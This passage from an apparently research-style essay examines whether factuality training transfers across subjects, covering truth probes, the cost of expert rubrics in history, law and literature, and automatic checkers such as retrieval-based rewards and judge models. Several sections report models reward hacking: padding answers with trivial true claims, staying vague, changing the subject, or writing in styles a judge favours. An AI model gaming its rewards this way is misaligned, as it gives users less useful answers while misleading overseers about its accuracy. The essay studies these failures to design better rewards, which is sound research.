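A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model's answers depend on it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question that the model usually answered wrongly or inconsistently. Factuality training could narrow this gap between the answers the probe selects and those the model usually gives, as it could the gap between stored and recalled facts.

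Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on a truth direction by adding that direction to the activations while the model writes. Cho and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and that subtracting the direction raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction came from the same dataset used in these tests, so they don't show that one direction can improve answers in several subjects.

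Ying and colleagues compared general and domain-specific directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions from SimpleQA. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model slightly more likely to favour correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly less likely to. The effects were small, and the general direction came partly from data on sycophancy, which may have made it a poor fit for factual questions. Still, a probe may be able to combine several narrower signals into a general one while the model's answers depend only on the narrower ones. If so, training in one subject would do little for accuracy in others.

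Training can also make a model's internal signals for different kinds of truth less alike. Probes for ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the pretrained version of Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.62 in the version trained to be an assistant.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can strengthen a shared signal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 41 training datasets to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the old probes to the new model's activations without retraining them. The probes' accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks rose from about 70% to about 75%. But learning to judge supplied answers isn't the same as learning to give correct ones, and because the training covered many datasets, the result doesn't show the effect of training on mathematics alone.

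The results from joint training suggest that covering varied subjects matters more than covering every subject. If factuality training works like probe training, a few rewards in each of many subjects would improve accuracy in an unfamiliar subject more than many rewards in one, and developers wouldn't need a reward for every subject. This inference may not hold, because a probe only learns to read a fixed model, while factuality training changes the model and can reward shortcuts such as short answers. Newman and colleagues' gains from probe-filtered training text don't show whether it holds, because they trained a separate probe for each domain.

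Even a truth signal shared across all subjects wouldn't help with a fact the model never stored. If the model never learned who commanded the losing side in a battle, for example, any probe would give much the same result for the correct name and a plausible wrong one.

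## Why is it hard to build rewards by hand for every subject?

If accuracy carries over only partly from one subject to another, developers could write separate rewards for each subject. For regional history or literary criticism, experts would have to write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer. The argument that developers can't do this for every subject has five premises, some stronger than others.

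### The case against full coverage

People ask about an enormous number of topics, but only a few come up very often. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a single topic can take. Six historians each wrote 100 questions about the examinations imperial China used to select officials, drawing on 125 books, articles and archives, and kept 400 of the questions. A similar set on another country's wars or taxes would need different sources and probably different historians.

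Someone also has to know each answer. Gao and colleagues note that historians usually specialize in one period or set of events. They tried using language models to help draft the reference answers, but the models made mistakes about what old terms meant and how events came about, so the historians wrote every answer themselves. At least one other historian then reviewed each question. Only a handful of people may know the sources on a minor battle well enough to do either job.

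Some answers go out of date. If a tax rate changes after an expert has written the answer key, the old key will train the model to give the wrong rate. Question writers can avoid this by specifying a date or version. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) revised a vague contract law question in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, to ask for a case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. That keeps the answer fixed, but users usually want to know the current rule. Answers change least in history, where the accepted name of a commander changes only if someone finds a better source.

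Question sets need maintenance even when the answers stay the same. Artificial Analysis has since cut its AA-Omniscience question set from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones.

Experts also disagree. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, asked two people with degrees in each field to judge whether claims written by language models were factual, using the same reference material. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

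kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. The two arts and humanities judges gave the same verdict on 73% of claims, but a kappa of 0.06 implies that chance alone would have produced about 71%. With only two judges per field, one unusually strict judge could cause such a low kappa. The arts and humanities topics also came from an encyclopedia of philosophy, so historians might agree more often.

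Experts seem to agree more readily about what an answer should contain. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of marking criteria for law and finance, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria their colleagues had written. But approving someone else's criterion is easier than reaching the same verdict separately.

Finally, some questions have no single right answer. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too subjective or contested to mark consistently, so their set covers the more settled part of its topic. Only 97 of their 10,891 marking criteria concern combining different scholars' views.

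### Two paragraphs, claim by claim

Most answers in the humanities mix claims that have a right answer with claims that don't. Suppose a model writes this (invented) paragraph about a minor battle in the English Civil War:

> Sir Thomas Hale led the royalists at the bridge on 14 March 1644. He had about 600 men. The parish clerk wrote that "the river ran red till dusk". Hale lost because his cavalry arrived late, and he deserves most of the blame.

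| Claim | Kind | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hale led the royalists | Checkable fact | Compare the name with an answer key |
| The fight took place on 14 March 1644 | Checkable fact | Compare the date with an answer key |
| The clerk wrote these words | Checkable fact | Search the parish register for them |
| Hale had about 600 men | Open to evidence | Give credit for a figure within the range that the records support |
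| He lost because his cavalry arrived late | Open to evidence | Give credit for citing evidence and considering other causes |
| He deserves most of the blame | Contested judgement | Give credit for sound reasons and a fair account of the other side, whatever the verdict |

Even checking the date requires some expertise. The English year then began on 25 March, so a document from the time would put this fight in 1643. A marker who didn't know this could reject a correct answer.

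The next paragraph is about a speech in Shakespeare's *Othello*:

> In Act 3, Othello says of Desdemona, "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee". Samuel Johnson explained "wretch" as a term of tenderness. Othello does not suspect her yet. The word "perdition" prepares the audience for his ruin. His love was always too extreme to last.

| Claim | Kind | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
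| Othello says these words in Act 3 | Checkable fact | Compare them with the play, allowing for differences between editions |
| Johnson explained "wretch" this way | Checkable fact | Look up Johnson's note |
| Othello does not suspect her yet | Open to evidence | Give credit for support from earlier and later lines |
| "Perdition" prepares the audience for his ruin | Open to evidence | Give credit for connecting the word to later scenes |
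| His love was always too extreme to last | Contested judgement | Give credit for arguing from the text and acknowledging other readings |

The speech comes from a question in *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), a set of 236 expert questions on language and literature. The question asks how the speech demonstrates Othello's jealous suspicions. The expert rejects this premise in the reference answer, saying that Othello has no suspicions at this point and that the speech expresses absolute love. That reading is sensible, but earlier in the same scene, Iago sees Cassio leaving Desdemona and mutters "I like not that", so a critic could argue that Othello is already uneasy. A reward based on the expert's answer would train the model to treat the critic's reading as wrong.

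An answer key can therefore cover the names, dates and quotations in both subjects if someone finds the sources, but not the explanations and verdicts, which are often what readers most want from a historian or critic. Rewards for those have to assess how well the model supports its claims, and a model might earn them by politely mentioning other views in everything it writes.

### What expert marking costs

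To mark such answers, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about Chinese law, each criterion tests one requirement, has a yes-or-no answer and is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is its total points divided by the most it could earn. For example, an answer that meets criteria worth 8 and 5 points but makes an error worth −4, out of a possible 20, scores (8 + 5 − 4)/20, or 45%.

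Three legal experts worked on each question in turn, and each expert received between $44 and $74 per question. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for 872 questions, or about $177 per question, and kept 649 in the final set. Finance tasks can take even more work. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) reports about 1,200 hours of work on 120 tasks, six for each of 20 professional procedures. That is about ten hours per task, including preparing the case files.

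The largest of these sets is HealthBench, which OpenAI built from conversations about health. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and calls the cost of such work prohibitive.

| Set | Subject | Writers | Questions or tasks | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 |
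| LexRubric | Chinese law | Legal experts | 649 | 12,337 |
| ProHist-Bench (Gao and colleagues) | Chinese imperial examinations | 6 historians | 400 | 10,891 |
| LALA | Language and literature | 11 scholars | 236 | One model answer per question |
| FinEvo-Bench | Finance | Two experts per rubric | 120 | 20 shared rubrics |

In *ProfBench* (2025), experts with doctorates, MBAs or similar experience also marked answers in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance. They judged more than 7,000 times whether an answer met a criterion.

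All these sets were designed as tests. Training needs separate questions, and possibly many more of them. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, which would cost about $25 million at LexRubric's price per question. But Cheng and colleagues got measurable gains from 3,000 questions per domain, which would cost about $530,000. A wealthy developer could afford either amount for one subject, so the argument depends on how many subjects need their own training questions.

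### How many questions would full coverage take?

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, apart from the price and the number of criteria per question, which come from LexRubric. Suppose that people ask about 200 subjects, that each subject has 500 topics, and that training on a topic takes 20 questions:

200 × 500 × 20 = 2,000,000 questions

Two million questions at $177 each would cost about $354 million and need 38 million criteria. If three experts spent an hour each on every question, the work would take six million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 3,300 people. If 5% of the questions went out of date each year, replacing them would cost another $18 million a year.

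The largest AI companies could afford this, but recruiting the specialists would be harder, especially for topics that only a few people in the world have studied.

The total also assumes that questions about one topic improve accuracy only on that topic. If they worked equally well for nine neighbouring topics, 200,000 questions would be enough, at a cost of $35 million. If they worked for 99 others, the cost would fall to $3.5 million. The scaling argument can't be used as evidence that there is little transfer, because it already assumes this. The trivia experiments suggest that questions help beyond their own topic, at least when the questions on other topics take a similar form.

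### How accuracy varies by subject

Current models do better in some subjects than in others, which might seem to show where rewards are missing. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, science with mathematics and engineering, and humanities with social sciences. Its main score is

100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

A model scores 0 if it declines every question or gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. It ranked first in law, software engineering and the humanities, while GPT-5.1 ranked first in business and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. So a model's rank in one domain was an imperfect guide to its rank in another.

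Scores are now much higher, even though the revised test omits the easiest questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. Those two figures imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong and that it declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. That rate is only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

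It is harder to tell which subjects models know best. Artificial Analysis scales scores separately for each domain, so its chart compares models on law but doesn't show whether they know more law than history. Raw scores would have a similar problem, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models found difficult. They also chose domains for their economic importance, used many sources from English-speaking countries, and required one short answer to every question. Such a test barely measures knowledge of regional history and doesn't measure skill at reading a novel.

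LALA does cover literature. Its human markers gave 17 models an average of 48.1% on propositional logic and 35.1% on literary analysis. The average was 25.4% on a group of questions that includes some with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. All 17 models scored zero when asked about a version of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. Claude Fable 5 did best overall, with 72.3%.

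Foster and colleagues conclude that the training after pretraining adds linguistic skills piecemeal, without a general ability to analyse language. This agrees with the subject-by-subject hypothesis, but their evidence is indirect because they compared finished models and did not train any on one skill to test another. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 2.7% before this later training to 40.5% after it, but the pretrained model may have failed simply because it hadn't learned to answer questions. Scores also varied more within logic than between logic and literature. Within logic, they ranged from 28% on mathematical intuition, which had only two questions, to 70% on probabilistic logic, which had only three.

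### Why low accuracy doesn't prove that a reward is missing

If a model answers 70% of science questions correctly and 50% of history questions, the gap may exist because developers rewarded it for accuracy in science and not in history. But its pretraining text may also contain less about the history topics, or the history questions may be more obscure. The history graders may be stricter or have worse sources. The model may also decline to answer more often in one subject. Model size matters too, since Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to recall more facts.

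Only training the model with rewards for history can distinguish between these explanations. If its score rose from 50% to 68%, the lack of those rewards would explain most of the gap. If it rose only to 52%, the model had probably never stored most of the answers it got wrong.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn against assuming that any extra training in a subject will help. They compared seven models that other developers had fine-tuned on scientific publications with nine general models, including those the seven were built from. Each model wrote paragraphs of about 200 words on 2,500 concepts in five fields and then listed references. The table gives median scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

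| Measure | General models | Scientific models |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by a survey article or encyclopedia entry | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| Claims supported by web search results | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| References that exist | 0.182 | 0.000 |

The scientific models did worse on all three measures and worded their claims slightly more confidently. The differences in factual support were small and varied between models. Fine-tuning lowered the average factual support score from 0.652 to 0.598 for one version of Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 0.627 to 0.632 for a version of Tulu-2-7B. The decline in references was more consistent.

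These models had plenty of scientific material to learn from, so a lack of it doesn't explain their errors. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten earlier knowledge or copied the assertive style of scientific papers, but their experiment didn't control for differences in training data and methods, so it can't identify the cause. It also doesn't show that rewarding true statements would fail in science, because training on publications is different from training with rewards.

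Abu Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of subjects is also uncertain. Claims about the arts and humanities had the least support from web searches, but the references in that field were more likely to exist. The researchers checked a sample of 35 genuine references and found ten that were irrelevant to the topic, all in the arts and humanities. They decline to rank the fields because the available evidence and the meaning of a "scientific fact" differ too much between them.

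### Rewards for kinds of behaviour

The best reply to the scaling argument is that developers may only need to cover every important kind of behaviour, not every topic. A historian who moves from studying battles to studying taxes has to learn new facts, but already knows not to invent a quotation or treat an estimate as an exact count. A model might learn such habits from a few subjects and apply them in the rest.

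Existing rubrics already reuse criteria in this way. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a part of HealthBench in which 34 criteria, shared across 3,671 conversations, cover critical behaviours such as referring someone to emergency care. LexRubric's experts agreed on eight standards for common situations, including missing information, legal uncertainty and urgent deadlines, before writing criteria for individual questions. *FinEvo-Bench* uses one rubric for all six tasks in each procedure.

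Covering behaviours would also be much cheaper. If there are 30 important behaviours and developers write 20 questions for each one in each of 50 varied subjects, they need 30,000 questions. At LexRubric's price, these would cost about $5.3 million, compared with $354 million for full coverage of topics. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits is some evidence for this approach, since rewards in health conversations improved behaviour elsewhere. Park and colleagues' results on belief revision are evidence against it.

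The reply works better for honesty and abstention than for recall, and much of what experts want to grade is factual. In ProHist-Bench, 59% of the criteria concern selecting and organizing facts, and in LexRubric about a third concern legal accuracy. Both sets also include criteria for more general skills.

Applying a general criterion can take detailed knowledge. "Corrects a false premise" is a useful criterion for any subject, but to apply it to the question about Othello's jealousy, a marker has to know what Othello believes at that point in the play. Writing the criterion once saves work only if someone or something can check each answer against the facts.

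## Can automatic checking supply feedback in every subject?

A program can do some of this checking. It can search for documents and compare an answer with them, have a judge model grade the answer, or score it with a reward model trained on labelled examples. These methods make it practical to score millions of answers, but they all make mistakes. When a checker accepts a false answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer again.

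### Comparing answers with documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, introduced a reward called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). They used real chatbot requests that called for checkable facts. Each request came with an existing answer, which they used as a search query to find and save up to ten web pages. During training, Qwen3-8B wrote several new answers to each request. For each answer, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with them. The answer scored 0 if Qwen3-32B found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

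An answer can therefore score 1 without being correct. A made-up claim passes if the passages don't cover the point, and "I don't know" always passes. The model could earn full marks by declining everything, so the training also penalizes it for drifting from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty and r is the reward, the best possible compromise on a single question is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

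Suppose that before training, the model names the right commander 30% of the time, names a wrong one 60% of the time and declines 10% of the time. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the probabilities of the right answer and "I don't know" by e², or about 7.4. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the model is right 62% of the time, declines 21% of the time and is wrong 17% of the time. It still gives the right answer three times as often as it declines. In theory, and on the questions it covers, the training reduces errors without changing the relative probabilities of the acceptable answers.

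The table compares Binary RAR with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. VeriScore scores answers claim by claim, using web documents, and the judge model rated overall quality from 0 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often another model picks the trained model's answers over a fixed set of alternatives. The last column covers ten tests, including AlpacaEval and tests of mathematics and code.

| Training | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Average of ten general tests |
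|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, judge model | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) reports reductions of 39.3% for long answers and 54.4% for short ones. Scores on all four mathematics and code tests rose slightly, and a smaller model's scores changed by about a point or less. This stability is partly due to the procedure, because Tong Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%.

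The trained model did better on short questions because it recognized when it didn't know the answer. On PopQA, it declined 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22% to 40%. But it answered only about 18% of all the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 20% before training. When the instructions required an answer to every question, its accuracy hardly changed (20.2% before training and 20.6% after), so it recalled no more than before. PopQA's short questions look little like chatbot requests, which suggests that the habit of declining carried over to a new form of question. The experiment didn't exclude any subject from training, so it can't show whether the habit also carries over to new subjects.

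### Why graded scores encourage vague and irrelevant answers

With a graded reward, such as the share of claims that documents support, a model can raise its score without correcting any errors. Suppose an answer about a battle makes four true claims and one false one, for a score of 80%. If the model adds 20 safe claims, such as that cavalry fought on horseback, the score rises to 24 out of 25, or 96%. Binary RAR gives both versions 0 because both contain the false claim. A graded score also falls when the model makes a true but specific claim that the documents don't mention, so the model scores higher by staying general.

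Tong Chen and colleagues found both problems. The model they trained with VeriScore wrote more superficial answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. They then rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and the model added less relevant true statements. When Qwen3-32B instead rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the trained model learned to write in the styles that Qwen3-32B rated highly.

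However, binary RAR still gives the model an incentive to be brief. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance of being free of errors, compared with 49% for one with 14 claims. In a run with a weaker drift penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. With the chosen penalty, its biographies still shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but nearly all the dropped claims were false, and the average number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

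A model can also change the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early training run in which they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said that details of his work were hard to find, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, they designed a reward with three parts:

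reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy. Because of the extra 1 in its denominator, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, while an answer with 20 claims scores 0.95 if all are supported. The second part, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, rewards relevance.

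They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
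| Accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the highest share of supported claims but the lowest win rate. This is reward hacking, and it would look like success if only factuality were measured. Xilun Chen and colleagues' main model was instead rewarded for accuracy and relevance, not detail. It made more supported claims than the original model, so its accuracy didn't come from saying less.

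These results also complicate the case for all-or-nothing rewards. Tong Chen and colleagues do not describe a relevance check in their VeriScore run, and a graded reward with such a check might have lost less on AlpacaEval. Programs graded both experiments, and Xilun Chen and colleagues did not use human checkers because of the cost.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of check to a model's written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini split the reasoning into claims and compared them with a knowledge base, and the model being trained earned up to 1 point depending on the share of claims the knowledge base supported. It also earned 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, plus 1 for using the required format. Li and Ng used a similar reward but gave no separate credit for declining.

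Ignoring the reasoning score, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average. This exceeds the 1 point for declining only when p is above two thirds, so KnowRL's reward should make a model decline often. On 300 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL training raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's refusals from 20.3% to 40.7% and reduced its wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its right answers stayed at 1.7%.

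The check on the reasoning may have contributed little to this. Ren and colleagues also trained the model with TruthRL, which gives credit for declining to answer but doesn't check the reasoning, and its wrong answers fell to 61.0%. For another model, TruthRL reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA more than KnowRL did. KnowRL did better for both models on a Chinese version of the test, even though its knowledge base was in English. Ren and colleagues think this suggests that the models learned a general habit of verification, but declining more often would have the same effect in any language.

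### Judges trained on problems with known answers

A judge model can grade an answer without documents, so it would be useful where documents are scarce, but it first needs to grade accurately. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on problems with known answers and then used it on problems whose answers were not known.

They took mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to compare, such as equations that can be written in many ways. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they wanted to improve, answered each problem 16 times, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers right or wrong. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B as a judge. It reasoned about each answer in writing, gave a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label. The trained judge then supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B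 on 3,000 other problems, without seeing any reference answers.

Qwen3-1.7B's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. Rewards from a judge that could see the reference answers did no better, raising the average to 43.2%. Qwen3-32B was nearly as good a judge without the special training, and its rewards raised the average to 41.9%.

The experiment included one test outside mathematics, on physics problems. The small model's score rose from 15.6% to 18.8% with the trained judge and to 16.5% with the untrained one. But it reached 17.8% when the model judged its own answers, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. Physics problems are also similar to mathematics, because they have definite answers that a solver derives by calculation.

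For open-ended chat, Aggarwal and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B compare pairs of its own answers to 1,000 requests without first training it as a judge, which they left to future work. Training on these comparisons raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 37.5% to 43.9%. None of their tests measured factual accuracy, so the higher score shows only that feedback from a judge can train a model to write answers that other models prefer, and those answers may not be more accurate.

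The judge row in the Binary RAR table is a direct test of this. Training Qwen3-8B to score well with an untrained judge raised the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In an example from Tong Chen and colleagues, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage. A judge trained on verdicts about facts might do better, but it would still have to know or look up a historical fact such as a commander's name, whereas a mathematics judge can find a mistake by working through the solution.

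A checker that is usually right can also make a model worse. In another of Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, a small checking model agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult comparisons between answers, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 95%. The set contained only comparisons on which two other checkers had disagreed, so the small checker was probably right more than 83% of the time in ordinary use. A model's average score across eight tests rose from 13.3% to 31.8% when it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B's rewards, but fell to 9.5% when it was trained with the small checker's.

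### Reward models trained on labelled examples

A reward model learns to score answers from examples that people or programs have labelled, and scores new answers without writing out any reasoning. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models still judge well outside the subjects they learned from. They trained LLaMA-30B on pairs of responses to an instruction, one good and one bad, to score the good one higher. They then tested it on pairs of a different kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

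After training on Python programming problems, the reward model picked the better answer to questions about United States history 84% of the time, which suggests excellent transfer between distant subjects. It did worse on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are popular misconceptions. There it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 93.9% after training on TruthfulQA itself. Always picking the response to which the pretrained model assigns the higher probability would be right 40.7% of the time. Relative to that baseline, training on Python gained 18.1 percentage points and training on TruthfulQA gained 53.2, a transfer ratio of 0.34.

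The reward models seem to have learned to prefer text that resembles the internet. Across all the tests, LLaMA-30B's choices matched the more probable response 70% of the time and the correct response 66% of the time. That preference works for well-known history, because people write the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. It fails on popular misconceptions, and it would be little help with a minor battle, because hardly anyone has written either the right answer or a wrong one.

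Training a reward model directly on truth works better. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, KLCF, that does this without searches during training. Beforehand, a pretrained model answers each question eight times, and a program checks the claims in its answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for that question, and the supported and refuted claims together are used to train a reward model to predict whether a claim is true. Training then rewards a model for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the reward model scores highly.

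Junliang Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B with the reward model's score as the only measure of factual quality. On Factory, a set of difficult questions from outside the training collections, the share of supported claims rose from about 30% to 49%. This suggests that a reward model trained on truth can be useful on new questions, though Factory may well share subjects with the training collections. The model also became too cautious. On questions about Wikipedia topics, its precision rose from 44% to 72%, but its recall fell from 66% to 37%. When training also used the checklist, precision was 55% and recall 68%, both better than before training.

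KLCF rewards a model for stating claims that the pretrained model already treated as true and that Wikipedia supports. Junliang Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could reinforce the pretrained model's mistakes, although the Wikipedia check should catch many of them. It can't catch mistakes about a battle that Wikipedia doesn't mention, for example. KLCF leaves claims with too little evidence out of both the checklist and the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to score them by extrapolating from better-documented claims.

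### Local history, copied errors and interpretation

Tong Chen and colleagues discarded every request for which they found fewer than three web pages, because so few pages often don't provide enough evidence to check an answer. This would have removed most questions like the one about the battle, which only two or three documents can answer. Keeping them wouldn't have helped much, because if no saved passage names the commander, every name scores 1 and GRPO has no difference between answers to learn from.

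The effect is gradual. Let p be the chance that a guess is right and d the chance that the checker catches a wrong one. Under Binary RAR, declining earns 1 and guessing earns p + (1 − p)(1 − d) on average, so declining is better by

(1 − p)d

If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, the advantage of admitting ignorance over guessing is about 0.86 when the checker catches 90% of errors and about 0.10 when it catches 10%. Checkers catch fewer errors in thinly documented subjects, so the reward for admitting ignorance is weakest where models are most often ignorant. A reward that requires support has the opposite problem, because it counts a true claim from an undigitized parish register as false. This teaches the model to leave out the detail that a local historian would value most.

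Documents can also share an error. The invented fight at the bridge took place on 14 March 1644 by the modern calendar, but a document from the time would give the year as 1643. Suppose a Victorian county history printed the old year without explaining it, and eight websites copied the book. Binary RAR would then give 0 to an answer with the correct modern date and 1 to one with the old year. Counting sources wouldn't help, because all eight depend on the same book. A historian would trace the date to the original record, which none of these checkers does.

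In literary criticism, the text is easy to check. A program can confirm that Othello calls Desdemona an "excellent wretch" more reliably than it can confirm almost any claim about a minor battle. But an answer might say that Othello doesn't suspect her yet, while a retrieved essay argues that he is already uneasy. A strict checker would mark the answer wrong, although this is a disagreement between critics and not an error. A lenient checker would accept any reading. Neither would measure how well the answer supports its reading.

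A judge model could grade the argument instead. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that without a verifiable signal, every reward is a proxy, which makes reward hacking more likely. A model might learn to cite the text often, whether or not the citations support its reading.

### Does the checker's own accuracy carry over?

Automatic checking removes the need for a reward in every subject, but it requires a checker that works in every subject. If developers can label answers only in mathematics and trivia, they have to hope that a checker trained on those labels is also accurate about regional history.

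Some checking methods require more transfer between subjects than others. A checker with good documents mostly has to compare claims against them, and spotting a contradiction between two dates is much the same task in history as in medicine. A checker without documents has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may fail on the same obscure facts as the model it grades. Access to sources reduces this problem. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a reward model that can use outside tools, though such a model still depends on what its tools can find.

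A few training examples from the new subject may help a lot. For most of the changes of subject or task that Clymer and colleagues examined closely, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target greatly changed how well the reward model did there. The exception was a reward model that had learned to prefer short answers, which kept doing so even when one in ten examples showed that a longer answer was better. Experts might therefore need to label only a few answers in each subject, instead of writing every reward by hand. They would also need enough labels to measure the checker's error rate, because someone who doesn't know the answers to questions about local history, for example, can't spot the checker's mistakes.

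Even a checker that passes such a test can fail later, because training changes the answers it has to grade. Aggarwal and colleagues trained two more judges on the same kind of mathematics problems, but with answers written by other models. Both became better at judging answers like those they had trained on. When used as a source of rewards for Qwen3-1.7B, however, they raised its mathematics average to only 41.1% and 40.4%, compared with 41.9% for the untrained judge. The judges were still grading mathematics, but the answers came from a different model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to be reliable in the worst case and not just on average, because the model being trained may learn to exploit its errors.
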